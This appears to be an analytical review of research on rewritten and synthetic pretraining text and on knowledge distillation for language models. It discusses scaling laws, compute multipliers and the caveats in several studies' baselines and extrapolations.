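Niklaus and colleagues found that the format of the rewritten text mattered more than the size of the rewriter. In most of their tests, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. The model scored 11.8 when trained on FineWeb-HQ alone and 13.8 when trained on DCLM alone, another natural corpus. Rewriting FineWeb-HQ pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the score to 13.1, still below DCLM. Four formats with more structure beat DCLM: tutorials scored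 14.3, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, tables 14.8 and mathematical word problems 15.3.

They used these four formats and the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. Its table version scored 17.2. Generation took about 14,700 hours of H100 time. REWIRE, an earlier set of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours, so FinePhrase used about a thirtieth of the chip time per token. FinePhrase is also free to download, so other developers can use it without generating the data themselves.

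The scores need careful interpretation because text rewritten as questions or tables resembles the tests. In one comparison, the table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a reading test, which alone raises the twelve-test average by about 1.6 points. The rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge the difference between better data and data that matches a benchmark's format.

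The effect of rewriting also depended on the source text. Mixing FineWeb-HQ with tutorials rewritten from its pages raised the score from 11.8 to 14.3. The same treatment did not improve DCLM, the better corpus, which scored 13.8 alone and 13.7 with the tutorials. A richer mix of formats might have helped DCLM more.

### A scaling law with a rewrite fraction

Roberts and colleagues measured how the benefit of rewriting changes with compute, whereas the studies above each compare a few recipes at a few sizes. They trained about 600 models at budgets of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At all but the two largest budgets, they varied the share of rewritten text from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The natural text was FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational content, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase. Their main test, Paloma, averages a model's loss over 16 kinds of text,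 including Wikipedia, social media and program code. Loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better.

Their scaling law is the basic one, except that its floor, the loss left even with unlimited size and data, depends on the rewrite fraction:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R)

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The second formula divides the test text into a part that natural text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better, weighted by λₙ and λₛ respectively. The λₙ term rises with R because removing natural text worsens coverage of the first part. The λₛ term falls with R because rewrites improve coverage of the second. ρₛ measures how well natural text covers the second part, and ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first. The law also includes a penalty for repeating natural text, which is zero here.

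On the fitted curve, the floor is lowest when about 33% of the text is rewritten, at 0.0825 bits per byte below the floor for natural text alone. Rewriting only 10% already lowers the floor by about 0.076, which explains why the best fraction depends on the budget. A small run does best with few rewrites, since the rewriter is large compared with the model and each further rewrite adds little. Rewriting takes relatively little of a large run's compute, so it makes sense to go nearly to 33%. The best fraction rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22.

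The best share of rewritten text also depends on the test. For general question answering, the fitted optimum approaches 77%, and for mathematics and code it reaches 100% at budgets within the experiment. Niklaus and colleagues scored models on benchmarks and found that 60–80% worked best, which is close to the question-answering figure. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied text and found that roughly 30% worked best, which is close to the Paloma figure.

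The largest test consisted of four runs at 10^22 FLOP each, 33 times the largest budget used for the forecast. Each run trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 76 billion tokens, with a different fraction of rewritten text. Loss was 1.061 bits per byte with natural text alone, 0.983 with 32% rewritten text, 0.988 with 50%, and 1.052 with only rewritten text. The predicted optimum, 32%, was the best of the four, slightly ahead of 50%. Its loss was 1.1% lower than forecast, which is a small error in loss but equivalent at this scale to using about 1.5 times the compute.

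The rewriter, SmolLM2, had an average score of 0.972. The 22-billion-parameter model came close to this average and beat the rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, so a model can learn from rewrites by a model that it outperforms on some kinds of text. Roberts and colleagues contrast this with Qin and colleagues' projection that paraphrasing would stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters.

### The saving at each budget

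The fitted law gives the compute needed for training on a mixture to match training on natural text alone. The figures below include the compute the 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter uses to generate text, and each uses the best rewrite fraction.

| Compute with natural text alone (FLOP) | Loss reached (bits per byte) | Compute with rewrites (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 1.44 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2 |
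| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4 |
| 10^21 | 1.14 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 6.5 |
| 10^22 | 1.07 | 8.7 × 10^20 | 12 |

The first row depends on a rewrite fraction of 2–3%, but the experiments tested no fractions between 0 and 10%. At 10%, that row's multiplier would be about 1.7.

On these numbers, rewriting substitutes for compute in the strongest sense, because the multiplier grows with the budget. But that growth follows from the form of the law, which assumes a constant reduction in loss, and matching a constant reduction takes more compute at larger scales. The reduction does seem to be constant within the tested range. Roberts and colleagues tested nine budgets spanning a factor of more than 3,000. When they subtracted the loss for natural text at each budget, 82 results fell on a single curve with a typical error of 0.004 bits per byte.

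The multiplier of 12 in the last row also needs little extrapolation. The law predicts that a mixture trained with 10^21 FLOP will do about as well as the natural-text run at 10^22, and Roberts and colleagues trained models at both budgets. Their results at 10^21 were 0.7–1.9% better than a forecast from smaller runs.

Larger multipliers are much less certain. Roberts and colleagues estimate that matching the mixture trained at 10^22 FLOP would take 5 times as many tokens of natural text. Since the model should grow along with the data, that means about 32 times the compute, far beyond any run in the experiment. Another fit to almost the same runs gives 12 times as many tokens, with a 95% interval of 6 to 45. Above a certain budget, the law predicts that no amount of natural text would match the mixture. One fit puts that budget at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 3.6 × 10^26. This prediction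 of an infinite saving is a good reason to look closely at the baseline.

### What the rewrites add

FineWeb-Edu contains little code and probably little social media language, because it is educational. The rewriter had trained on large amounts of mathematics and code. The results at 10^22 FLOP suggest that the rewrites helped mostly by filling these gaps. About a third of the average improvement comes from Paloma's program code source, where loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. Five collections of social media text account for another 43%. On eight sources of ordinary web, news, encyclopaedic and scientific text, the improvement averages 0.0065 bits per byte, less than a tenth of the overall average.

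The fitted law is consistent with this. Its constant ρₛ ended at the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, 1 in 10,000, so under the law FineWeb-Edu has almost none of the material that the rewrites cover better. But a developer with plentiful natural text could add natural code and mathematics instead. The experiment didn't include that baseline, and I expect it would remove much of the saving.

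Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the work on DCLM, the better natural corpus, with 40 small runs at 9 × 10^18 and 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Rewriting still helped, but the best fraction of rewritten text fell to about 8% and the gain to 0.006 bits per byte, about a fourteenth of the gain on FineWeb-Edu. These runs did not count the compute used to generate the rewrites. Under the fitted law for DCLM, a gain of that size saves about 10% of the training compute at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, and generating the rewrites uses roughly that much. If the gain stayed constant up to 10^22 FLOP, the multiplier at that scale would be about 1.2, compared with 12 on FineWeb-Edu.

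Switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM also lowered loss more than rewriting FineWeb-Edu did. At 10^22 FLOP, the DCLM law gives a loss of about 0.91 for natural text alone, compared with the 0.983 that FineWeb-Edu reached with rewrites. This is consistent with Niklaus and colleagues' finding that tutorials did not improve DCLM. Neither result rules out larger gains from other formats or at larger scales, since the DCLM evidence comes from small models and few recipes.

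### From lower loss to capability

Mathematics and code improved the most. At 10^22 FLOP, replacing natural text with a mix containing 32% rewritten text lowered the loss on mathematical answers from 1.328 to 0.842 bits per byte, and on code from 1.042 to 0.587. Training on rewritten text alone lowered these losses further, to 0.800 and 0.529. But loss on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, rose from 2.794 to 3.140 when half of the text was rewritten. These losses measure how well a model predicts a reference answer. Roberts and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the problems or write programs that run.

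On general question answering, where accuracy was measured, the compute saving almost disappears. The model trained on natural text answered 61.9% of questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for the model trained with 32% rewritten text and 59.4% for the one trained only on rewritten text. A method can therefore have a compute multiplier of 12 for average loss and save hardly any compute for a particular capability.

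Factual errors may also not show up in the loss. Roberts and colleagues found arithmetic mistakes, invented details and a contradiction of the source among the rewrites they inspected, but did not measure how common such errors were.

### The rewriter's own training

None of these multipliers includes the compute used to train the rewriter, SmolLM2. Training it on 11 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times the budget of the largest run that used its rewrites. If that compute were counted as part of the run, it would exceed the compute saved many times over.

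However, many runs can use the same rewriter. At the multiplier of 12, each run saves about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, so about a dozen runs of that size would save as much compute as was used to train the rewriter. At the DCLM multiplier of 1.2, it would take about 60 runs. A small developer can reasonably leave out the compute used to train an open model, but a laboratory training the most capable model so far has no better-trained model to use as a rewriter.

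## Experiments on rewritten training text when natural text runs short

A developer that has used all the suitable text it can find can still buy more compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at only 3% a year, far slower than that of training compute. Rewriting then has a different purpose, to turn spare compute into text that may be nearly as useful as new pages. The baseline is repetition, meaning training on the same text several times, which uses no compute beyond the training itself.

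Researchers usually report data efficiency, meaning how many times as much natural text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. This differs from a compute multiplier, since a method can match a baseline trained on five times as much natural text while using thousands of times as much compute. But repeating the same text eventually stops lowering a given model's loss. If a method can still lower the loss past that point, no amount of repetition can match it, so its compute multiplier over repetition at that model size is infinite.

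### What a repeated or paraphrased token is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured repetition and paraphrasing on a single scale. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, an open pretraining corpus, and added up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens. Their law changes only the data term of the basic scaling law:

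L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ the number of derived tokens (repeated or paraphrased), and η the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one, from 0 to 1. If r is the ratio D′/D, then

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

The first few derived tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones, and later ones less and less. R* sets the ceiling (it has nothing to do with the rewrite fraction R). However many derived tokens the developer adds, the corpus is never worth more than D(1 + R*) fresh tokens. The ceiling in turn depends on the size of the model and the corpus:

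R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the fit gives ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For paraphrasing, it gives 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30.

For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens of natural text, or 20 per parameter, R* is about 4 for repetition and 0.7 for paraphrasing. Eight extra passes over the text are worth 4 × (1 − e^−2), or about 3.5 fresh corpora, while the same number of paraphrased tokens is worth only 0.7 of a corpus. Nine passes over the original text therefore do as much as one pass over 4.5 times as much fresh text, but use twice the compute. Paraphrasing uses even more because the text must also be generated, which Qin and colleagues do not count. Their rewriter, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, uses nearly twice as much compute to produce a token as the 600-million-parameter model uses to train on it.

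At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition only for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. The comparison did not count the compute used to produce the paraphrases. For a 50-million-parameter model, producing a paraphrased token takes 23 times as much compute as training on it, and this ratio is largest for the small models where paraphrasing did best.

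Qin and colleagues also project that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. That projection assumes that the corpus grows along with the model, as the ceilings from their fitted constants show:

| Model parameters | Natural text (tokens) | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |
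| 7 billion | 12 billion | 4.1 | 1.2 |

With the corpus fixed at 12 billion tokens, the larger model benefits slightly more from paraphrases than the smaller one. A larger corpus, however, lowers the ceiling. At a given model size, doubling the natural text reduces R* by about 25% for repetition and 65% for paraphrasing. So under this law, rewriting helps developers most when they are very short of text, and very little when they have nearly enough.

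The extrapolation is unreliable, however. When Qin and colleagues refitted the law on only their 14- and 30-million-parameter models, its predictions for models 2 to 20 times as large were typically off by about 8%. In the example above, the law predicts that paraphrasing lowers the 600-million-parameter model's loss by about 5%, so an 8% error could hide the whole effect.

### How far careful repetition can go

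Rewriting can look more useful than it is if the baseline repeats text with poorly chosen training settings. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise because the models memorised the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily with model size, towards a predicted limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best run with ordinary settings.

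Kim and colleagues got better results still with an ensemble. They trained several copies of a model from different random starting points, each with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what ordinary training would reach with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

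The five-model ensemble used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each model made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies. That is more than 10,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens. The fitted curves suggest that the gain in data efficiency stays roughly constant as the corpus grows, but the experiments covered only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

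Using the ensemble also requires running all its models, unless a single model is trained to learn from it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained on natural text alone. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text instead, a new model of the same size still outperformed it, reaching a loss of about 3.43. The generated text was unfiltered, but mixing it with the original text avoided model collapse.

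The largest claim comes from training Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks. One model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, which the paper reports as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for the ensemble. But the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings. On 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeating the data alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, so the larger run might also have improved with better settings.

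### A rewriter trained on the same text

In most studies of rewriting, the model that rewrites the text was trained on far more text than the model being trained. Roberts and colleagues removed most of that advantage, so their experiment comes closest to the situation of a laboratory with no better model to use. They used a fixed set of 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

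For each model size, they first trained a rewriter with the same number of parameters on one pass over the stock. A model trained only this way can't reliably follow instructions, so they fine-tuned it on 1,000 pages rewritten by GLM-5.2, a stronger outside model. The fine-tuned rewriter then restated the stock repeatedly in the four FinePhrase formats. The chosen rewriters did not write well. By the ratings of two judge models, they would beat SmolLM2 in only 28–39% of comparisons.

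Roberts and colleagues measured compute in passes, where one pass is the compute needed to train the model once on the whole stock of natural text. Because the rewriter is as large as the model, generating a rewritten token and training on it takes 1.67 times as much compute as repeating a natural one. They tested budgets of 3 to 24 passes and six values for the fraction of training tokens that were rewrites. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best fraction rose from 0.13 at 3 passes to 0.71 at 24. In the run with a fraction of 0.71, about a third of the compute generated the rewrites, and the model trained nearly 5 times on the natural text and once on 58 billion rewritten tokens.

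The best fraction rises because rewrites take the place of harmful repetition. The scaling law includes this as a penalty:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

T is the stock of natural text, so (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over it, and P and s are fitted constants. The penalty is zero up to the first full pass and then grows with each pass, but a larger share of rewrites reduces it. When the law was fitted to budgets of up to 18 passes, the rewrite fractions it predicted to be best for the 21- and 24-pass budgets gave losses within 1.14% of the lowest loss tested.

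At 24 passes, the 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.512 bits per byte on natural text alone, compared with about 1.165 for the best mixture. Much of that gap comes from overfitting, which a developer would avoid by stopping earlier. The best saved version of the natural-text run had a loss of 1.241, which reduces the mixture's advantage from about 0.35 to 0.08. Rewrites alone reached 1.264, which is worse than repeating natural text and stopping early.

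The remaining advantage may also depend on the baseline. Roberts and colleagues took their training settings from a search on a 156-million-parameter model and scaled them by batch size and number of tokens, but not by the number of passes. Stronger weight decay helped a lot in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so settings chosen for repetition might narrow the gap further.

Counting the compute used to train the rewriter hardly changes the result. That training takes one pass, which adds a third to the compute at the smallest budget but only 4% at the largest. The natural-text runs got worse after three passes, so more passes would not have helped them, but the extra compute could instead go to a larger model. At nearly equal compute, the 3-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 1-billion-parameter model in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 0.09 bits per byte on average at the largest budgets.

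A model can learn from rewrites by a model that has read the same text because it doesn't extract everything from a page in one form, and another form may help it learn more. An ideal reader would learn nothing from the rewrites beyond whatever the 7 million tokens of GLM-5.2 rewrites added. The rewriter's ability seems to matter little here. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes at each budget's best mixture.

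The gains again depended on the task. On mathematics and code, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with some rewrites at every budget. On general question answering, natural text alone was best up to 6 passes, and for the smallest model it was best at all budgets but one.

### The dispute over large models

Roberts and colleagues respond to the projection that paraphrasing fails beyond 7 billion parameters by citing their 22-billion-parameter run, which had a lower loss with rewrites than without. The results seem to conflict, but they come from quite different tests.

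Qin and colleagues added paraphrases to a fixed corpus, whereas the 22-billion-parameter run had plenty of natural text and replaced some of it with rewrites. Their law implies that this replacement cannot lower the loss, because a derived token is worth at most as much as a fresh one. The run's loss nonetheless fell by 7%. Better estimates of the law's constants could not explain this drop, so the form of the law is wrong, at least in that setting.

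The choice of test text probably explains most of the difference. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents from the corpus they trained on. Roberts and colleagues used Paloma, where the improvement was mainly on code and social media text, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. A rewrite can help more than a fresh page if it supplies something the fresh pages do not. The rewriter is unlikely to be the reason, because both groups used SmolLM2 and nearly the same formats.

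Roberts and colleagues' experiments with scarce text are a fairer comparison, and the disagreement there is smaller. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens, Qin and colleagues' constants give an R* of about 5.9 for repetition and 3.9 for paraphrasing, so both should help considerably. Roberts and colleagues found that combining the two worked best. Qin and colleagues fitted each method separately and acknowledge that combinations may do better.

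Neither group tested the disputed case, in which a model of at least 7 billion parameters trains on about 20 tokens of natural text per parameter and then on paraphrases of the same pages. The small gains in the 22-billion-parameter run give little reason to expect much from paraphrasing ordinary web text in that case.

### Longer documents and adaptive rewriters

A different kind of rewrite may help more if plain paraphrases soon stop helping. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of natural text, with repetition and weight decay already tuned. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each page up to 32 times. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much natural text, and then levelled off.

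They then joined all the rewrites of a page into one long document that ended with the original, instead of shuffling them among other pages, and data efficiency rose to 1.64. Another version split the original page into pieces and inserted model-written reasoning that led from each piece to the next, which raised data efficiency to 1.80. The advantage over ordinary rewrites grew with the number of rewrites, from 0.02 in loss at 4 per page to 0.07 at 32. Most of this growth came from longer training, because the model could train on the long documents for about five times as many steps before overfitting. With the settings chosen for ordinary rewrites, the advantage stayed roughly constant as the number of rewrites grew.

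By the budget formula, generating 32 ordinary rewrites per page takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, around seven times as much as training on them. The rewrites give the developer the equivalent of about 96 million extra tokens of web text.

The generator had also learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so part of the gain may be distillation. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation. Rewrites from the same generator helped more when the student was five times as large, although a student closer to the generator in ability should have less to learn from it. This also agrees with Qin and colleagues' constants, which give a slightly higher ceiling for a larger model on a fixed corpus. Nor is the benefit just another form of ensembling, since rewrites lowered the predicted limit for large ensembles by at least 0.12, whereas text that a model wrote for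 its own copy did not.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, adapt the rewriter to what the model has yet to learn. Their method, SynPro, works in a cycle:

1. The model trains on natural and rewritten text until its loss on a reference set stops improving.
2. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, then updates the rewriter. It rewards rewrites that are well written, faithful to the source page and useful to the model at that stage.
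3. The updated rewriter restates the whole corpus, and the model continues training with the new text added.

In the SynPro experiments, models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters had a tenth of the natural text that compute-optimal training calls for. Measured by accuracy on nine benchmarks, SynPro matched training on 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as repeating the text did. At the two larger sizes, it also beat training on an equal amount of unique natural text.

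Yu and Xiong conclude that developers have underused natural text rather than exhausted it. However, SynPro relies on several outside models, including a pretrained 1-billion-parameter rewriter and a judge trained on labels from Google's Gemini. Its reward for usefulness comes from FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, so it may favour text that resembles benchmark questions. Outscoring unique natural text on benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than achieving a lower loss would be.

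The rewriter's share of the compute should fall as the trained model grows. Generating a token with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter takes 1.7 times as much compute as training the 400-million-parameter model on it once, but only a third as much as training the 2-billion-parameter model on it once. Repeated passes over the rewrites spread the rewriter's compute over more training, while scoring and reinforcement learning add to the compute needed.

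Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately and misses the links between them, which are another source of training signal. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these links by training a generator on the model's own corpus, so it needs no stronger generator. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the method, it first finds pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. A model then learns to write one document of a pair from the other, and uses this ability to write new documents from the whole corpus. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model with up to a trillion training tokens, and report that it improved the model in comparisons at equal compute. This test is much larger than the others in this setting.

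### A projected plateau at 300 billion tokens

How much synthetic text can a developer use before it stops helping? Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, put the point of diminishing returns near 300 billion tokens. Their system, SynthLLM, selects mathematical web pages, extracts concepts from them and combines concepts from different pages into new questions, which open models then answer. They continued training Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the results and measured the share of wrong answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their law for this error rate is

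error = B/(D₀ + D^b) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D₀ represents what the model learned in pretraining. The law correctly predicted accuracies of 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model after 4.5 billion synthetic tokens.

But 300 billion tokens is 67 times as many as the largest runs used. The law also predicts that the 3-billion-parameter model will overtake the larger one, scoring 83.1% against 82.6% at a trillion tokens. This seems unlikely for two models trained on the same data, and suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the measured runs. The result also comes from one mathematics test and models that had already finished pretraining, so it does not set a general limit on synthetic text.

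Generating the text takes a lot of compute here too. Roberts and colleagues describe the generator as a 123-billion-parameter model. At that size, writing each token takes about five times as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model on it, not counting the compute for reading the source pages. Much of the smaller models' improvement may have come from the generator's knowledge of mathematics rather than from the web pages.

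## Experiments on learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce what a teacher model does, and the compute behind the teacher's abilities replaces part of the student's own training. The transfer of knowledge from a stronger model is the goal here, whereas in rewriting experiments it is mostly a complication. How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on whether the student's developer must also supply the compute for the teacher.

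### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns from one correct token at each position, such as "sofa" after "she sat on the". A teacher might give "sofa" 40%, "chair" 35% and "floor" 15%, and a student that trains on these probabilities learns from one sentence that all three words are reasonable. Its loss at each position is

−Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the word in the text and 0 for all others. To supply the probabilities, the teacher has to read the training text.

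A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's written answers to a set of prompts, as on any other text. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, but the answers only cover situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to continue, and errors can build up over a long answer.

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the teacher grade text that the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the company published in October 2025, describes four steps:

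1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a reward, ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. A training update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If they agree, the reward is zero. In one published example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

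Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer. If 5,000 tokens of reasoning end in a wrong answer, the reward doesn't show where the mistake was. In on-policy distillation, the teacher model scores every token the student writes. It can score an unfinished answer, and it only has to read the student's text, which is faster than generating text.

### A scaling law for students

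Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied the version that uses probabilities. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some runs varied the student's size and training tokens while keeping the teacher fixed, and others varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher with long training can teach a student as well as a large one with short training.

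Their law for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c×f) × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

L_T is the teacher's loss, and N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are constants, fitted to 697 runs. Everything after the first L_T is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, as in the basic scaling law. The factor in square brackets is close to zero when the teacher is weak compared with what the student could learn alone, so the student ends up about as good as its teacher. When the teacher is much stronger, that factor approaches 1 and the student ends up much worse than its teacher.

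The law fits to within about 1%, but it cannot describe a student that outperforms its teacher, because every factor in its second part is positive. Some students in the experiments did outperform their teachers.

### One student under different accounts

In an example calculated from the paper's published constants, a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.54 after ordinary training on 10 billion tokens. A teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, has a loss of 2.00. With that teacher, the same student reaches 2.39 on 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training would need about 44 billion tokens to reach that loss, so using the teacher reduces the compute for the student's own training by a factor of 4.4.

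The table shows how this multiplier changes when the developer's compute includes the teacher's. For comparison, it also shows a smaller teacher trained for much longer. The calculations use the rule of 6 FLOP to train and 2 to read, whereas Busbridge and colleagues also count attention. A multiplier below 1 means that distillation takes more compute than ordinary training.

| What the developer pays for | Teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, 155 billion tokens | Teacher with 1.82 billion parameters, 512 billion tokens |
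|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Also running the teacher | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Also training the teacher, for one student | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The larger teacher produces a slightly better student, but running it on 10 billion tokens takes five times as much compute as the student's entire training. Busbridge and colleagues therefore recommend a small teacher with very long training when the teacher already exists and the developer only needs compute to run it. If the developer must train the teacher but can store its probabilities for reuse, it is best to train the teacher at the ordinary ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

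Ordinary training always takes less compute than distillation if the teacher's training is counted against a single student, since otherwise training two models would be a more efficient way to learn from text than training one. In the worked case, a developer who stored the large teacher's probabilities would need to train about 70 students of this size before the total savings matched the compute used on the teacher. Fewer students would be needed if they were larger, because each one would save more compute.

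Even when the teacher's compute is not counted, the saving shrinks as the student trains for longer. With the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, the law predicts a multiplier for the same student of 4.4 at 10 billion tokens, 1.8 at 100 billion and about 1 at a trillion, which is beyond the range of the experiments. Distillation helps the student reach the best loss its size allows sooner, but does not lower that loss. With unlimited data, distillation from an ideal teacher ends at the same loss as ordinary training, and distillation from any other teacher ends at a slightly higher one. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but did not test this.

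The budget at which distillation loses its advantage grows with the size of the student, so a large student benefits at budgets where a small one no longer would, provided that its teacher is still better than it is. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens has less to learn from the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher, so its multiplier is only 1.7. Keeping the saving constant as students grow requires ever better teachers, and the developer of the most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher.

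These results concern loss on one web corpus. Most of the models scored close to chance on harder tests such as school mathematics problems, so the law is weak evidence about reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training on written answers too, but did not test this.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Past some point, a better teacher can make the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. For the 500-million-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts that replacing a teacher whose loss is 2.0 with one whose loss is 1.8 raises the student's loss from 2.31 to 2.33, which cuts the compute multiplier from 1.8 to 1.2. That difference in the student's loss is no larger than the law's typical error, but Busbridge and colleagues also observed better teachers producing worse students in their runs.

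They explain it with a simplified model in which teacher and student both build an answer from components, and the teacher has a fixed total weight to spread over them. A more capable teacher puts some of its weight on components the student lacks, which leaves less for the ones they share. The student copies these reduced weights and does worse than it would have with a less capable teacher. In small networks trained on an artificial matching task, giving the teacher more data harmed the student, as did making the teacher larger, so the gap does not depend only on size.

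Larger teachers have brought little benefit in other experiments too. In *KDFP* (2026), which also trains students on a teacher's internal representations, the best average score dropped by 1.3% when a 6.9-billion-parameter teacher replaced one with 2.8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab found that an 8-billion-parameter student learned slightly better from an 8-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 32 billion.

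### Style and ability

An early objection to distillation was that students learn to sound like their teachers without becoming as capable. Gudibande and colleagues argued this in 2023 about small models trained on the answers of commercial ones, a practice that developers still dispute. In Thinking Machines Lab's summary, a student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

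Busbridge and colleagues trained 198-million-parameter student models on only the teacher's most probable token at each position. The students became overconfident, giving their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified, and more training made this worse. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities did not become overconfident.

A student model also seems to need a source of facts other than the teacher's style. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on internal company documents. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the scores were 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using prompts unrelated to the documents, then raised them to 41% and 83%. Most of the knowledge therefore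 came from the documents, while distillation brought instruction following close to its original level.

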